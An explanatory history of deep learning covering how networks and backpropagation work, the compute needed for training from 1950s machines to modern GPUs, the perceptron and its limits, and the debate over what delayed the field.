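# The origins of deep learning: backpropagation, graphics hardware and the turn to scale

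## What a deep network computes and what training costs

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic arranged in layers and loosely modelled on nerve cells. A network contains many adjustable numbers, and training changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs agree with the examples. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Deep networks now do most automatic image and speech recognition, and the language models behind chatbots are deep networks too.

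The first trainable networks date from the late 1950s. Mathematicians and engineers had worked out the main training algorithm, backpropagation, by about 1970, and it became famous in 1986. Yet deep networks took over image recognition only after 2010, running on chips designed for video games. The obvious explanation for the delay is that computers were too slow. Judging that explanation requires knowing what arithmetic a deep network does and how much of it training takes.

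### Units, layers and the loss

The smallest part of a network is a unit. It multiplies each of its several input numbers by a weight, an adjustable number specific to that connection. It then adds the products and another adjustable number, called the bias, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum.

A unit with inputs of 0.5 and 1, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5 computes the sum 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Its activation function then turns this sum into an output. A threshold unit outputs 1 for any sum above zero and 0 otherwise, so here it outputs 1. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a sum s, gives 0.62. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it gives 0.5.

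A layer is a row of units that all receive the same inputs. If x is the list of inputs, b the list of biases and W a table of weights with one row per unit and one column per input, then the whole layer computes

y = f(Wx + b)

where f acts on each sum separately. In a multilayer perceptron the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, with one or more hidden layers between the input and the output. They are "hidden" because the training examples give correct answers only for the last layer. Nobody supplies the right outputs for the units in the middle.

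Without the activation function f, extra layers would be pointless. Two layers would compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, a single layer with a different table of weights. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared many methods of reading handwritten digits. A single layer of weights got 12% of the test digits wrong, while a network with one hidden layer of 300 units got 4.7% wrong.

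Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and that measure is the loss. A simple choice is to take the difference between each output and its correct value, square it, and average over the examples. Gradient descent then changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (derivative of the loss with respect to that weight)

The derivative measures how fast the loss rises as this one weight rises. If it is positive, the rule lowers the weight. The learning rate η, a small constant, scales the step. This rule can't train a threshold unit because the unit's output is flat everywhere except at the jump, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show which way to change the weight. Sigmoids and ReLUs avoid this problem or have it much less.

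Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights in a single backward pass, by carrying an error signal from the output layer towards the input. Nudging each weight in turn and running the network again would take 238,000 extra runs per example for a network with 238,000 weights. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) explain in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that the general method behind backpropagation needs only a small constant multiple of the computation used to run the network once.

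### A batch of examples makes one matrix multiplication

A network that reads images of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs. If its first hidden layer has 300 units, W has 300 rows and 784 columns. The network can process 100 images at once if they form the columns of a 784 × 100 table X. The layer's main work is then the product WX, a 300 × 100 table in which each entry is one unit's weighted sum for one image.

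To compute one entry, the machine takes one row of W and one column of X, multiplies them pair by pair, and adds up the products. This takes 784 multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition. Nearly all neural-network arithmetic consists of multiply-adds. Because no entry depends on any other, 30,000 small processors could in principle compute one each at the same time. This makes the job suit a GPU, a graphics chip that does the same arithmetic on many pixels at once. The backward pass also consists of matrix products, so it splits up in the same way.

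The computations within a layer can run in parallel, but each layer must wait for the one before it, and the backward pass needs the results of the forward pass. Extra processors therefore help a wide network with large batches more than a deep, narrow one.

Processing images in a batch saves reads from memory, though the number of multiply-adds stays the same. For a single image the machine fetches 235,200 weights and uses each of them once, while for 100 images it fetches the same weights and uses each 100 times. In general, multiplying an N × P table by a P × M table takes N × P × M multiply-adds but only N × P + P × M numbers from memory, so the arithmetic grows faster than the memory traffic. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, gives this as a large part of the reason today's networks consist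 mostly of matrix products.

Memory access already limited training speed in the 1980s. *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed* (Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues, 1988) described two ways of training networks on Warp, a $350,000 machine at Carnegie Mellon University with ten processors in a row. The first program gave each processor a tenth of the units in every layer, but its speed was limited by how fast each processor could fetch weights from its own memory. The second program gave nine of the processors ten examples each and streamed the weights past them, so that each processor used every arriving weight ten times. The tenth processor added up the weight changes and applied them. The weights therefore stayed fixed for 90 examples at a time, which the group thought harmless because a single update is usually small compared with the weight itself.

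### Counting the work for one network

The network with 784 inputs, 300 hidden units and 10 outputs, one for each digit, has 784 × 300 + 300 × 10 = 238,200 weights, leaving out 310 biases. For each training image, a program runs the network forward, carries the error signal back, computes the slope of the error for each weight, and updates the weights. The table counts the multiply-adds this takes per image, with the weights updated after every image.

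| | Input to hidden | Hidden to output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 235,200 | 3,000 | 238,200 |
| Forward pass | 235,200 | 3,000 | 238,200 |
| Error signal, backward | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Slopes for the weights | 235,200 | 3,000 | 238,200 |
| Update | 235,200 | 3,000 | 238,200 |
| Total multiply-adds | 705,600 | 12,000 | 717,600 |

The zero is there because the first layer has no layer below it to receive the error signal. The total is about three multiply-adds per weight per image.

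Three is also a good rule for deeper networks, though for a different reason. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, counted the operations for several kinds of network and checked the counts with a profiler, a program that records what a chip does. In a deep network trained with large batches, the weights are updated so rarely that the updates add little computation, but nearly every layer has to pass an error signal down. The forward pass, the error signal and the slopes each take about the same amount of computation, which gives the factor of three. With large batches, the yardstick network would need a factor of only about two, because almost all its weights are in the first layer, which has no layer below it to pass an error signal to.

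The 60,000 images come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers put together in the 1990s and still use as an exercise. MNIST did not exist in 1986, so this calculation is a way to compare machines, not a description of an experiment from that time. One pass over the images takes 717,600 × 60,000, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁰, multiply-adds. That takes five days at 10⁵ multiply-adds a second and 0.04 seconds at 10¹².

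Both speeds correspond to real machines. Pomerleau and colleagues reported that the Ridge 32 trained a text-to-speech network at 50,000 connections a second. The Ridge 32 was roughly as powerful as the VAX-11/780 minicomputer. Their count includes the forward and backward work for each connection, which takes two or three multiply-adds, so the machine did 100,000 to 150,000 multiply-adds a second. Warp ran the same network at 17 million connections a second. At that rate the yardstick pass would take 14 minutes.

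A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. A multiply-add is therefore two FLOP, but some software counts it as one, so published figures can differ by a factor of two for that reason alone. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s as the average peak speed of the hardware used in a sample of research papers from 2012, and 3.35 × 10¹² for 2014. A speed of 10¹² multiply-adds a second, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, falls between the two.

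### Why one pass is not enough, and why peak speed flatters

Training a network takes many passes. The slope of the loss holds only for the current weights, so a long step in that direction can easily increase the loss, and the steps have to be short. The slope from one image or a small batch is also only a rough estimate of the slope for the whole collection, so successive steps partly undo one another. All the layers change together, so the weights into the output layer adapt to hidden units that are still changing. Depth makes training harder because the error signal can shrink on its way down, leaving the lowest layers with very little signal to learn from.

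Methods that also measure the curvature of the loss could take longer steps, but *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) showed that most of the classical ones are impractical for large networks. So researchers pass over the training data many times. LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a network that applies the same small sets of weights at every position of an image, for 20 passes over 60,000 digits, cutting the basic learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.00001. The error on new digits settled at 0.95% after about ten passes. Pomerleau and colleagues used 40 passes over about 50,000 simulated road images to train a network of 105,084 weights to steer a van. Training took three and a half hours on Warp and would have taken seven weeks on the Ridge 32.

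At 10⁵ multiply-adds a second, training the yardstick network for 20 passes takes 100 days, and that is a single attempt with one learning rate and one number of hidden units.

The 0.04 seconds at the fast end is too low because it assumes that the machine runs at its peak speed. Manufacturers calculate peak speed by multiplication. For Nvidia's A100 chip, course notes from the University of Washington multiply 432 cores by 1.41 billion clock ticks per second and 512 FLOP per core per tick to get 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The chip reaches that speed only if every multiplier is in use on every tick.

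Some of a chip's arithmetic units are usually waiting for data. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, compares how fast a chip calculates with how fast it can read its memory. On Nvidia's H100, the two take equal time at a batch of about 300 examples, where for a language model each word or piece of a word counts as an example. With smaller batches, memory sets the speed, and a large layer that handled one example at a time would run at well under 1% of peak. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, the chip designer Carver Mead (2022) attributes most of the energy that digital hardware uses to moving data and only a small part to arithmetic.

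Estimates of how much of its peak speed a chip reaches depend on who measures and what they measure. The DeepMind engineers put the usual ceiling for an H100 at 80–85%. Epoch AI measured 30–75% on image networks running on single GPUs, and suggests assuming about 30% for large language models, which have to be spread over many chips. The first figure is probably what a well-arranged matrix product can reach, while the others describe whole training runs. Older machines also fell short of their peak. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on a 200 MHz processor. With 345,308 connections and 10 to 20 passes through the training set, that works out to between two and seven million multiply-adds a second, or at best one every 28 clock cycles. Warp, which streamed its weights, did far better, using roughly 70% of its peak.

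Even at a third of peak, though, the yardstick pass takes an eighth of a second instead of five days.

### Was computing power the missing piece?

Those numbers strongly support the slow-computer explanation. People learned most of what they know about training networks by trying variants, and someone who waits three months for each result cannot try many. Pomerleau and colleagues complained in 1988 that slow simulators were holding back research on larger networks.

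But other things changed along with the machines. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues attributed the previous decade's shift from hand-built to trained systems to cheap computers with fast arithmetic, large databases, and better learning techniques. They also wrote that training LeNet-5 in 1989 would have taken several weeks and more data than were available. Weeks of training would have been unpleasant but possible. The lack of data was harder to get around, because the gap between a network's error on its training examples and its error on new ones widens as the network's capacity grows and narrows only as examples accumulate. Faster machines make it practical to train larger networks, which then need more examples.

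Technique mattered too. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists a network with 1,000 hidden units that had a 4.5% error rate in 1998, and one with 800 hidden units and a different loss that had a 1.6% error rate in 2003. The later network was smaller, so size can't explain the gain, though its makers may well have trained it for longer.

For years, many researchers believed that gradient descent would get stuck in local minima, points where every small step increases the loss even though the loss is lower elsewhere. Researchers who expected the method to fail had little reason to give it 100 days of computer time or to ask for a faster computer. LeCun and colleagues counted the discovery that local minima rarely matter in practice among the events that made the method respectable.

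If a lack of computing power held deep learning back, old networks should have started to work, more or less unchanged, on faster machines, and the few people with unusually fast machines should have succeeded early. If the problem was data, technique or expectations, faster machines should have made little difference.

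## The perceptron and the hidden-layer problem, 1957–1969

Many of the first trainable networks were purpose-built machines. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, gives two reasons for this, drawing on interviews with several of the people involved. Digital computers were scarce around 1960, and some of the builders thought the brain worked on quite different principles from them. The best-known machine was the Mark I Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and his group built at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, with money from the US Navy.

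Rosenblatt began publishing on the perceptron in 1957. In July 1958, before the hardware existed, he showed the press a simulation of it on an IBM 704 computer. After 30 to 40 examples, the simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of its field in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

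### The Mark I and its learning rule

The Mark I filled a room. It had 400 photocells in a 20 × 20 grid, 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit was wired to up to 40 photocells, chosen largely at random. Each wire added 1 to the unit's sum or subtracted 1, and the unit output 1 if the sum reached its threshold. Training left this first layer fixed and adjusted only the weights between the association units and the response units. Each weight was a motor-driven potentiometer, a variable resistor like a volume knob. Olazaran counts 512 of these potentiometers.

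The perceptron's association units sit between input and output, but Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams (1986) did not count them as hidden units, because a person fixes their input connections and they learn nothing.

The learning rule for each adjustable weight is

new weight = old weight + η × (t − o) × x

where t is the correct output of the response unit, o its actual output, x the output of the association unit at the other end of the connection, and η a small constant. All three outputs are 0 or 1. If the response unit is right, nothing changes. If it outputs 0 where it should output 1, the rule adds η to the weight of every association unit that is on, and the sum will be higher the next time the same picture appears. The opposite mistake lowers the same weights.

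In 1960 Rosenblatt published the perceptron convergence theorem. If some setting of the weights gives the right output for every training picture, the perceptron's learning rule finds such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights. Marvin Minsky of MIT, later the perceptron's chief critic, said that at first he did not believe the theorem.

*Historical Context and Timeline*, a university course page, credits the standard version of the proof to Novikoff (1962). Each picture is a list x of the association units' outputs, with an extra 1 for the bias. The weights w all start at zero, and η is 1. Suppose some list of weights u, scaled to length 1, puts every sum on the correct side of zero by at least a margin g. Each correction adds x to w or subtracts it, and either way w·u rises by at least g. A correction happens only when w·x is on the wrong side of zero,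 so the squared length of w rises by at most R², where R is the length of the longest x. After k corrections, w·u is at least kg and the length of w is at most R√k. Since w·u cannot exceed the length of w, kg ≤ R√k, so k ≤ (R/g)².

The perceptron convergence theorem limits the number of weight corrections needed in training if some setting of the weights classifies every training picture correctly. That limit can be very large when the margin separating the classes is narrow. The theorem does not guarantee correct answers on new pictures, and if no correct setting exists, the weights keep changing.

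The perceptron had serious difficulty with new pictures. It treated two pictures as similar if they lit many of the same photocells, so a square on the left had nothing in common with a square on the right. Rosenblatt openly admitted this. In his 1962 book he also listed fifteen unsolved problems, and he considered separating a figure from its background among the most baffling.

### What one layer cannot compute

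For many tasks no correct setting of the weights exists at all. The smallest example is exclusive or, usually written XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Take a single threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, which outputs 1 when its sum is above zero. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

- inputs 0, 0 give 0, so b ≤ 0
- inputs 1, 0 give 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- inputs 0, 1 give 1, so w₂ + b > 0
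- inputs 1, 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the first and last conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two inequalities cannot both hold, so no such unit exists.

One hidden unit removes the difficulty. It outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives the two inputs directly, with weights of 1 and a bias of −0.5. One active input gives a sum of 0.5 and an output of 1. Two active inputs give 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 and an output of 0.

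Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, point out that a single threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, all except XOR and its opposite. The share falls quickly as inputs are added, to 104 of 256 functions with three inputs and 1,882 of 65,536 with four.

The people building the machines already knew about these limits. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to show how severely a single layer limits a network. He added that intermediate layers would overcome the limit, but that nobody had found a general way to train them.

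### ADALINE and MADALINE

The closest approach to a method came from Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, and his doctoral student Marcian Hoff. In 1960 they published a learning rule for a device called ADALINE, short for "adaptive linear neuron". It was a single threshold unit with outputs of +1 and −1, but the rule measured the error before the threshold, on the weighted sum s itself:

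new weight = old weight + η × (t − s) × x

If the correct answer is +1 and the sum is 0.2, the unit's output is already right, so Rosenblatt's rule would leave the weights alone. Widrow and Hoff's rule still adjusts them to bring the sum closer to 1. It follows the slope of the squared error (t − s)², which exists everywhere and equals −2(t − s)x for each weight, so the rule is gradient descent on one layer. According to Widrow and Lehr, its inventors used it for several months before they noticed this. When no perfect setting exists, the rule settles near the least squared error, whereas Rosenblatt's keeps changing the weights without settling.

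Widrow's hardware was also smaller. It replaced the motor and potentiometer with a "memistor", a resistor about a centimetre long that could be adjusted by electroplating, and an ADALINE fitted into a small suitcase.

MADALINE, for "multiple ADALINEs", combined several of these units and decided the output by a fixed majority vote. When the vote was wrong, the training procedure changed as few units as possible. For example, if the correct answer was +1 and three of five units had output −1, it adjusted whichever of the three had the sum closest to zero. This worked because the second layer was fixed, so Widrow's group could work out which change in the first layer would flip the vote. They built a version with 1,000 weights.

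This reasoning fails with two adjustable layers, because an error in the output may come from the second layer's weights or from any of the hidden units, and no one knows what the hidden units should have output. In 1962 Widrow described a procedure that adapted the first layer first and the second only if that failed. He reported success with three hidden units and one output unit, but the procedure had no guarantee of working and led to no further progress. Almost thirty years later he summarized the effort to Olazaran: "Tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." By the mid-1960s his group had moved on to antennas and signal processing, and telephone engineers were soon using the one-layer rule to cancel echoes.

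A third group, at Stanford Research Institute (SRI), could not solve the same problem. Its machine, Minos, had 6,600 adjustable weights made of magnetic cores, feeding a fixed majority vote like MADALINE's. Charles Rosen, who led the work, told Olazaran that everybody there knew training a second layer was the critical problem.

### Why they kept the threshold

Gradient descent had worked for one layer, but thresholds in the hidden units kept it from working for two. A threshold's output is flat on either side of its step, so the slope of the error with respect to a hidden unit's weights is zero. Widrow and Hoff had avoided the problem by measuring the error before the threshold, but they could do that only for a unit whose correct output they knew. Removing the thresholds from the hidden units would have restored the slopes but made the two layers equivalent to one. The hidden units needed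 a different activation function, such as a sigmoid.

Nearly everyone kept the threshold, although sigmoids are not hard to think of and Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a section on units with continuous outputs. Part of the reason was a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which treated nerve cells as all-or-none switches and showed that networks of them could carry out logical operations. This gave anyone who wanted to imitate the brain a reason to use such switches. They were also cheap to build, and Widrow and Lehr note that a digital machine computes a threshold more easily than a smooth curve.

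Liu offers further guesses in an online history of backpropagation. Researchers may have thought of learning as a way to construct logical functions, or they may have distrusted gradient descent because it could get stuck. Liu's top guess is bad luck. The biology was also less settled than the all-or-none picture implies. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, that John von Neumann described nerve cells as partly analog in lectures he was preparing when he fell fatally ill in 1955.

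Rosenblatt tried to train both layers with what he called a "back-propagating" procedure. It used rules of thumb to assign errors to the hidden units based on the errors at the output units. He found that the first layer had to change much more slowly than the second or the system became unstable. Liu found no gradient descent in Rosenblatt's book, even for one layer.

### Two ways around the problem

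Two researchers far from the American groups did train hidden layers in the 1960s.

Alexey Ivakhnenko, working in Kyiv, published a method with Valentin Lapa in 1965 that trained a network one layer at a time. In its usual form, each unit computes a quadratic formula from two inputs. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients so that the unit by itself predicts the final answer as well as possible. The method keeps the units that do best on separate data, uses their outputs as inputs for a new layer, and stops when another layer no longer helps. Every hidden unit has a known target, the final answer, so no error signal has to travel backwards. However, early layers can't learn features that are useful only in combination with later ones.

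Shun-ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematical engineer, took the approach to training hidden layers that later became standard. He finished his doctorate in 1963 and moved to Kyushu University, where he and other young researchers formed a group to study the perceptron. In *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks*, a Science Portal interview that followed the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, he recalls that on/off units confined learning to the last layer. The group replaced these units with "analog neurons", whose outputs vary continuously. A small change in any weight then changes the final answer a little, and differentiation shows which way to adjust the weight. Amari published the idea in 1967.

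Slides from a talk by Amari (2018) reproduce an example from his 1968 textbook, a network that computes

v₁ × max(w₁·x, w₂·x) + v₂ × min(w₃·x, w₄·x)

Here each w is a list of weights and x is the list of inputs. The maximum function has a bend, but it has a slope almost everywhere. For any given input, the larger of the two sums passes through, and gradient descent changes the weights that produced it. With w₁ = (1, −1), w₂ = (−1, 1), v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, the network computes XOR, because it outputs the absolute difference between the two inputs, which is 1 exactly when they differ.

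Amari told Science Portal that the method that became famous in 1986 was the same idea as his own. He said that by then computers had improved enough for people to run large simulations, and that his theory had been forgotten. This is his own account of his priority, given half a century later, and other people have claims to the credit. But he is at least half right about the computers. The IBM 704 could do about 12,000 floating-point additions a second, and multiplied more slowly. Even at 12,000 multiply-adds a second, the yardstick network of 784 inputs and 300 hidden units would have needed about six weeks for one pass over its 60,000 images.

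The IBM 704 that Rosenblatt used in 1958 was fast enough for a small demonstration of a hidden layer learning by gradient descent. An XOR network with two hidden units has nine weights and biases. At three multiply-adds for each, 10,000 passes over the four possible inputs take about a million multiply-adds. The 704 could have done this in well under an hour, even allowing for slow multiplication and the time needed to compute a sigmoid.

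Some groups found it harder than others to get computer time. Rosen said that SRI had no computer when Minos began, and one arrived only in June 1964. The centres of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, had far better access.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Minsky belonged to that rival camp. In 1963 he and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had just arrived at MIT, set out to find what perceptrons could not do. Their book, *Perceptrons*, appeared in 1969. The Mark I could have computed XOR, the problem for which the book is often remembered, because an association unit wired to both inputs can act as the hidden unit described above without any training. Minsky and Papert asked how many inputs the association units need, and called the largest number that any one unit receives the order of the perceptron.

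Minsky and Papert's clearest result concerns parity, or whether the number of lit pixels in a picture is odd. Suppose a perceptron computes parity correctly for pictures of n pixels, and each of its association units receives at most k pixels. Rearranging the pixels does not change parity, so the perceptron still works if its inputs are rearranged, and so does the average of all the rearranged versions. The averaged sum depends only on the number m of lit pixels, and it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be positive for every odd m from 0 to n and, after a tiny shift of the bias, negative for every even m. It therefore crosses zero n times, which requires a polynomial of degree at least n, so at least one association unit must receive every pixel in the picture.

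The other famous result is about connectedness, whether all the lit pixels form a single figure. The simplest argument assumes that each association unit covers only a small circle of the picture. Take a long, unconnected figure that becomes connected if either its left end or its right end changes, but not if both do. No unit covers both ends, so changing the left end adds p to the sum S and changing the right end adds q, whatever the other end looks like. The perceptron needs S ≤ 0, S + p > 0, S + q > 0 and S + p + q ≤ 0, which are the XOR conditions again. Even without the limit to small circles, the order grows with the picture. For a 100 × 100 grid, some units need connections from many hundreds of pixels, against at most 40 in the Mark I.

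These are limits on what the network can represent with any weights, so a faster machine would not have helped. An ordinary serial program, however, can check connectedness with very little memory.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied to *Perceptrons* in 1970 that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. The book's cover shows two patterns, one connected and one not, and hardly anyone can tell which is which by looking. Block's reply is fair if the aim is to model human perception, but weaker if the aim is to build a useful machine. He also objected that perceptron researchers had always regarded the one-layer version as a temporary step.

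Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several trainable layers. They wrote that they saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over, and offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem. In 1968 they had admitted in *Linear Separation and Learning*, which was both a memo and a chapter of the book, that they had no unifying theory of the learning procedures then in use.

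### Did the book end the funding?

An Open University course page gives the standard account. Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* exposed the perceptron's weaknesses, many people credit it with ending the generous funding, and cuts to US government money then slowed all of AI in the early 1970s.

Perceptron research was already losing funding before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. The Army's contract with SRI for Minos, a neural-network machine, ended in January 1966. The SRI group hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's students, to teach them the programming language LISP, and went on to build a mobile robot called Shakey with money from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Frank Rosenblatt continued his research, but Marvin Denicoff, who handled grants at the Office of Naval Research, told the sociologist Mikel Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to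 raise more money well before the book came out. The Navy's grants were $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA could give millions, but Rosenblatt could not offer it a practical application. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at the Navy, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the components of the time.

Politics also played a part. Growth in US science funding slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 military budget required the research it funded to have a direct military use. At a memorial after Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, a Cornell colleague said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the amendment. This does not fit easily with Denicoff's account, though neither man blamed the book, and Olazaran could not establish when the money stopped.

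In defense of the standard story, Minsky's arguments were in circulation long before 1969. He had published some of them in 1961, argued with Rosenblatt at conferences, and consulted for SRI. Minsky told Olazaran that he and Papert began the project when perceptron researchers were seeking money for bigger machines, and Papert later admitted to some hostility. Olazaran accepts that the arguments did damage early and calls the book the "last push". But the SRI researchers and Widrow said their own lack of progress was a main reason they left, and they had little motive to make this up.

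Haigh disputes the other half of the story, that AI research as a whole collapsed. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), he counts the members of SIGART, then the main US society for AI researchers. It had 1,241 in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is a better measure of interest than of funding, and Haigh allows that the few laboratories that depended on ARPA contracts may have suffered. Still, a field growing this fast had room for neural networks if people had wanted to work on them. Haigh's earlier column cites a citation study that found work on neural networks prominent until the early 1960s and far less cited than symbolic work in the 1970s and 1980s.

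*Perceptrons* probably did its harm among people choosing what to work on after 1969. Minsky told the *New Yorker* in 1981 that he thought he and Papert had spent a year too long on the book and proved all the easy conjectures, which left nothing for students to do.

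## Backpropagation before 1986

With Amari's smooth units of 1967, the loss had a slope for every weight, but a program training a large network has to recompute hundreds of thousands of these slopes after each step. Backpropagation makes this practical. Between 1960 and 1974, control engineers, a Finnish student studying rounding errors and an American student working on political forecasting worked out forms of it, but almost nobody interested in neural networks noticed.

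### The backward recursion

Any numerical calculation is a list of small steps, whose values can be numbered u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on in the order a program computes them. The first few are inputs, and each later value comes from one or two earlier ones by a simple operation such as an addition, a multiplication or an exponential. The list becomes a graph when an arrow is drawn from each value to every value computed directly from it, and no arrow points back to an earlier step.

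Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gives a small case with two inputs, u₀ and u₁, and three steps:

- u₂ = φ₂(u₀, u₁)
- u₃ = φ₃(u₁, u₂)
- u₄ = φ₄(u₂, u₃)

Each φ stands for some smooth operation, and u₄ is the result. Let dᵢⱼ be the slope of step i on its own, meaning how fast uᵢ rises as uⱼ rises while the step's other input stays fixed. These slopes are easy to find. If u₄ is the product u₂ × u₃, for instance, then d₄₂ is simply u₃. Let gⱼ be the slope of the final result with respect to uⱼ when every later value is free to respond. Then

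gⱼ = the sum of gᵢ × dᵢⱼ over all steps i that use uⱼ directly

To see why, change uⱼ by a tiny amount ε. Each step i that uses uⱼ directly passes on a change of dᵢⱼ × ε, and each of those changes moves the result by gᵢ times as much. For small changes the effects add up. Since the formula for gⱼ needs the g of every later step that uses uⱼ, the program has to start at the end, where g₄ = 1, and work back:

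- g₃ = d₄₃
- g₂ = d₄₂ + g₃d₃₂
- g₁ = g₂d₂₁ + g₃d₃₁
- g₀ = g₂d₂₀

Ordinary calculus gives the same slopes by following every path from an input to the result, multiplying the d's along each path, and adding up the products. That takes seven multiplications here, compared with four for the recursion, because paths from different inputs end with the same steps, which the recursion computes only once. The saving grows quickly with depth. A network with ten hidden layers of ten units each has ten billion paths from one input to one output, but those paths use only 920 connections, and the recursion processes each connection once.

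### One pass with numbers

Take a network with two inputs, two sigmoid hidden units and one output unit that passes on its sum unchanged. The inputs are 1 and 0.5, and the correct output is 1. The forward pass, with weights picked for easy arithmetic, goes like this:

- hidden unit 1 has weights 1 and −1 and bias −0.5, so its sum is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and its output is 0.5
- hidden unit 2 has weights 0.5 and 1 and bias 0, so its sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and its output is 0.731
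- the output unit has weights 2 and −1 and bias 0, so it gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.731 = 0.269

The loss is the squared error, (0.269 − 1)² = 0.534.

The backward pass starts from the loss. The slope of the squared error with respect to the output is 2 × (0.269 − 1) = −1.462. Each hidden unit's output affects the loss only through the output unit, so the slope with respect to that output is −1.462 times the weight on the connection. This gives −2.924 for hidden unit 1 and +1.462 for hidden unit 2.

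Widrow and Rosenblatt lacked these two numbers. The signs show that the loss would fall if unit 1's output rose and unit 2's output fell, and the sizes show how strongly each change would affect the loss.

The signal then passes back through the sigmoid, whose slope is h(1 − h) when its output is h. This slope is 0.25 for unit 1 and 0.197 for unit 2, so the slopes for the two sums are −2.924 × 0.25 = −0.731 and 1.462 × 0.197 = 0.287. With threshold units the signal would stop here, because their slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold itself.

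The slope for any weight is the slope for its unit's sum times the number that the weight multiplies. A bias multiplies 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent changes all nine weights and biases:

| Weight or bias | Before | Slope of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden 1 | 1 | −0.731 | 1.073 |
| Input 2 to hidden 1 | −1 | −0.366 | −0.963 |
| Bias of hidden 1 | −0.5 | −0.731 | −0.427 |
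| Input 1 to hidden 2 | 0.5 | 0.287 | 0.471 |
| Input 2 to hidden 2 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.986 |
| Bias of hidden 2 | 0 | 0.287 | −0.029 |
| Hidden 1 to output | 2 | −0.731 | 2.073 |
| Hidden 2 to output | −1 | −1.069 | −0.893 |
| Bias of output | 0 | −1.462 | 0.146 |

Running the network forward again with the new weights gives an output of 0.626 and a loss of 0.140, about a quarter of the previous loss.

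Changing one weight at a time and recomputing the loss is slower, but it confirms the slopes. Raising the first weight in the table from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss from 0.5344 to 0.5272. That is a slope of about −0.729, close to the −0.731 from the backward pass. The two differ slightly because a step of 0.01 is not infinitely small.

### What the backward pass costs

That check is the method of finite differences. It takes n + 1 runs of a network with n weights, so even the little network needs ten runs.

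The amount of computation in the backward pass depends on the number of steps in the calculation and hardly at all on how many of the inputs are weights. Multiplying u = a × b takes one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, because the slope for a is the slope for u times b, and the slope for b is the slope for u times a. Additions need no multiplications in either direction. So for any calculation made of additions and multiplications, the result and all its slopes together take at most three times as many multiplications as the result alone. Griewank gives a case that reaches this limit exactly, the determinant of a certain kind of matrix. In a neural network, a is a weight and b is the output of the unit below, so the two backward multiplications produce the slope for the weight and part of the error signal. Together with the forward multiplication, they account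 for the factor of three for deep networks.

This result is called the cheap gradient principle, and specialists were slow to absorb it. In 1982 the optimisation expert Phil Wolfe complained of a common misconception that evaluating a function of n variables and its gradient takes n + 1 times as much computation as evaluating the function alone. He put the usual ratio at 1.5. Griewank himself rediscovered the method in the summer of 1987, when a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much work as the function itself.

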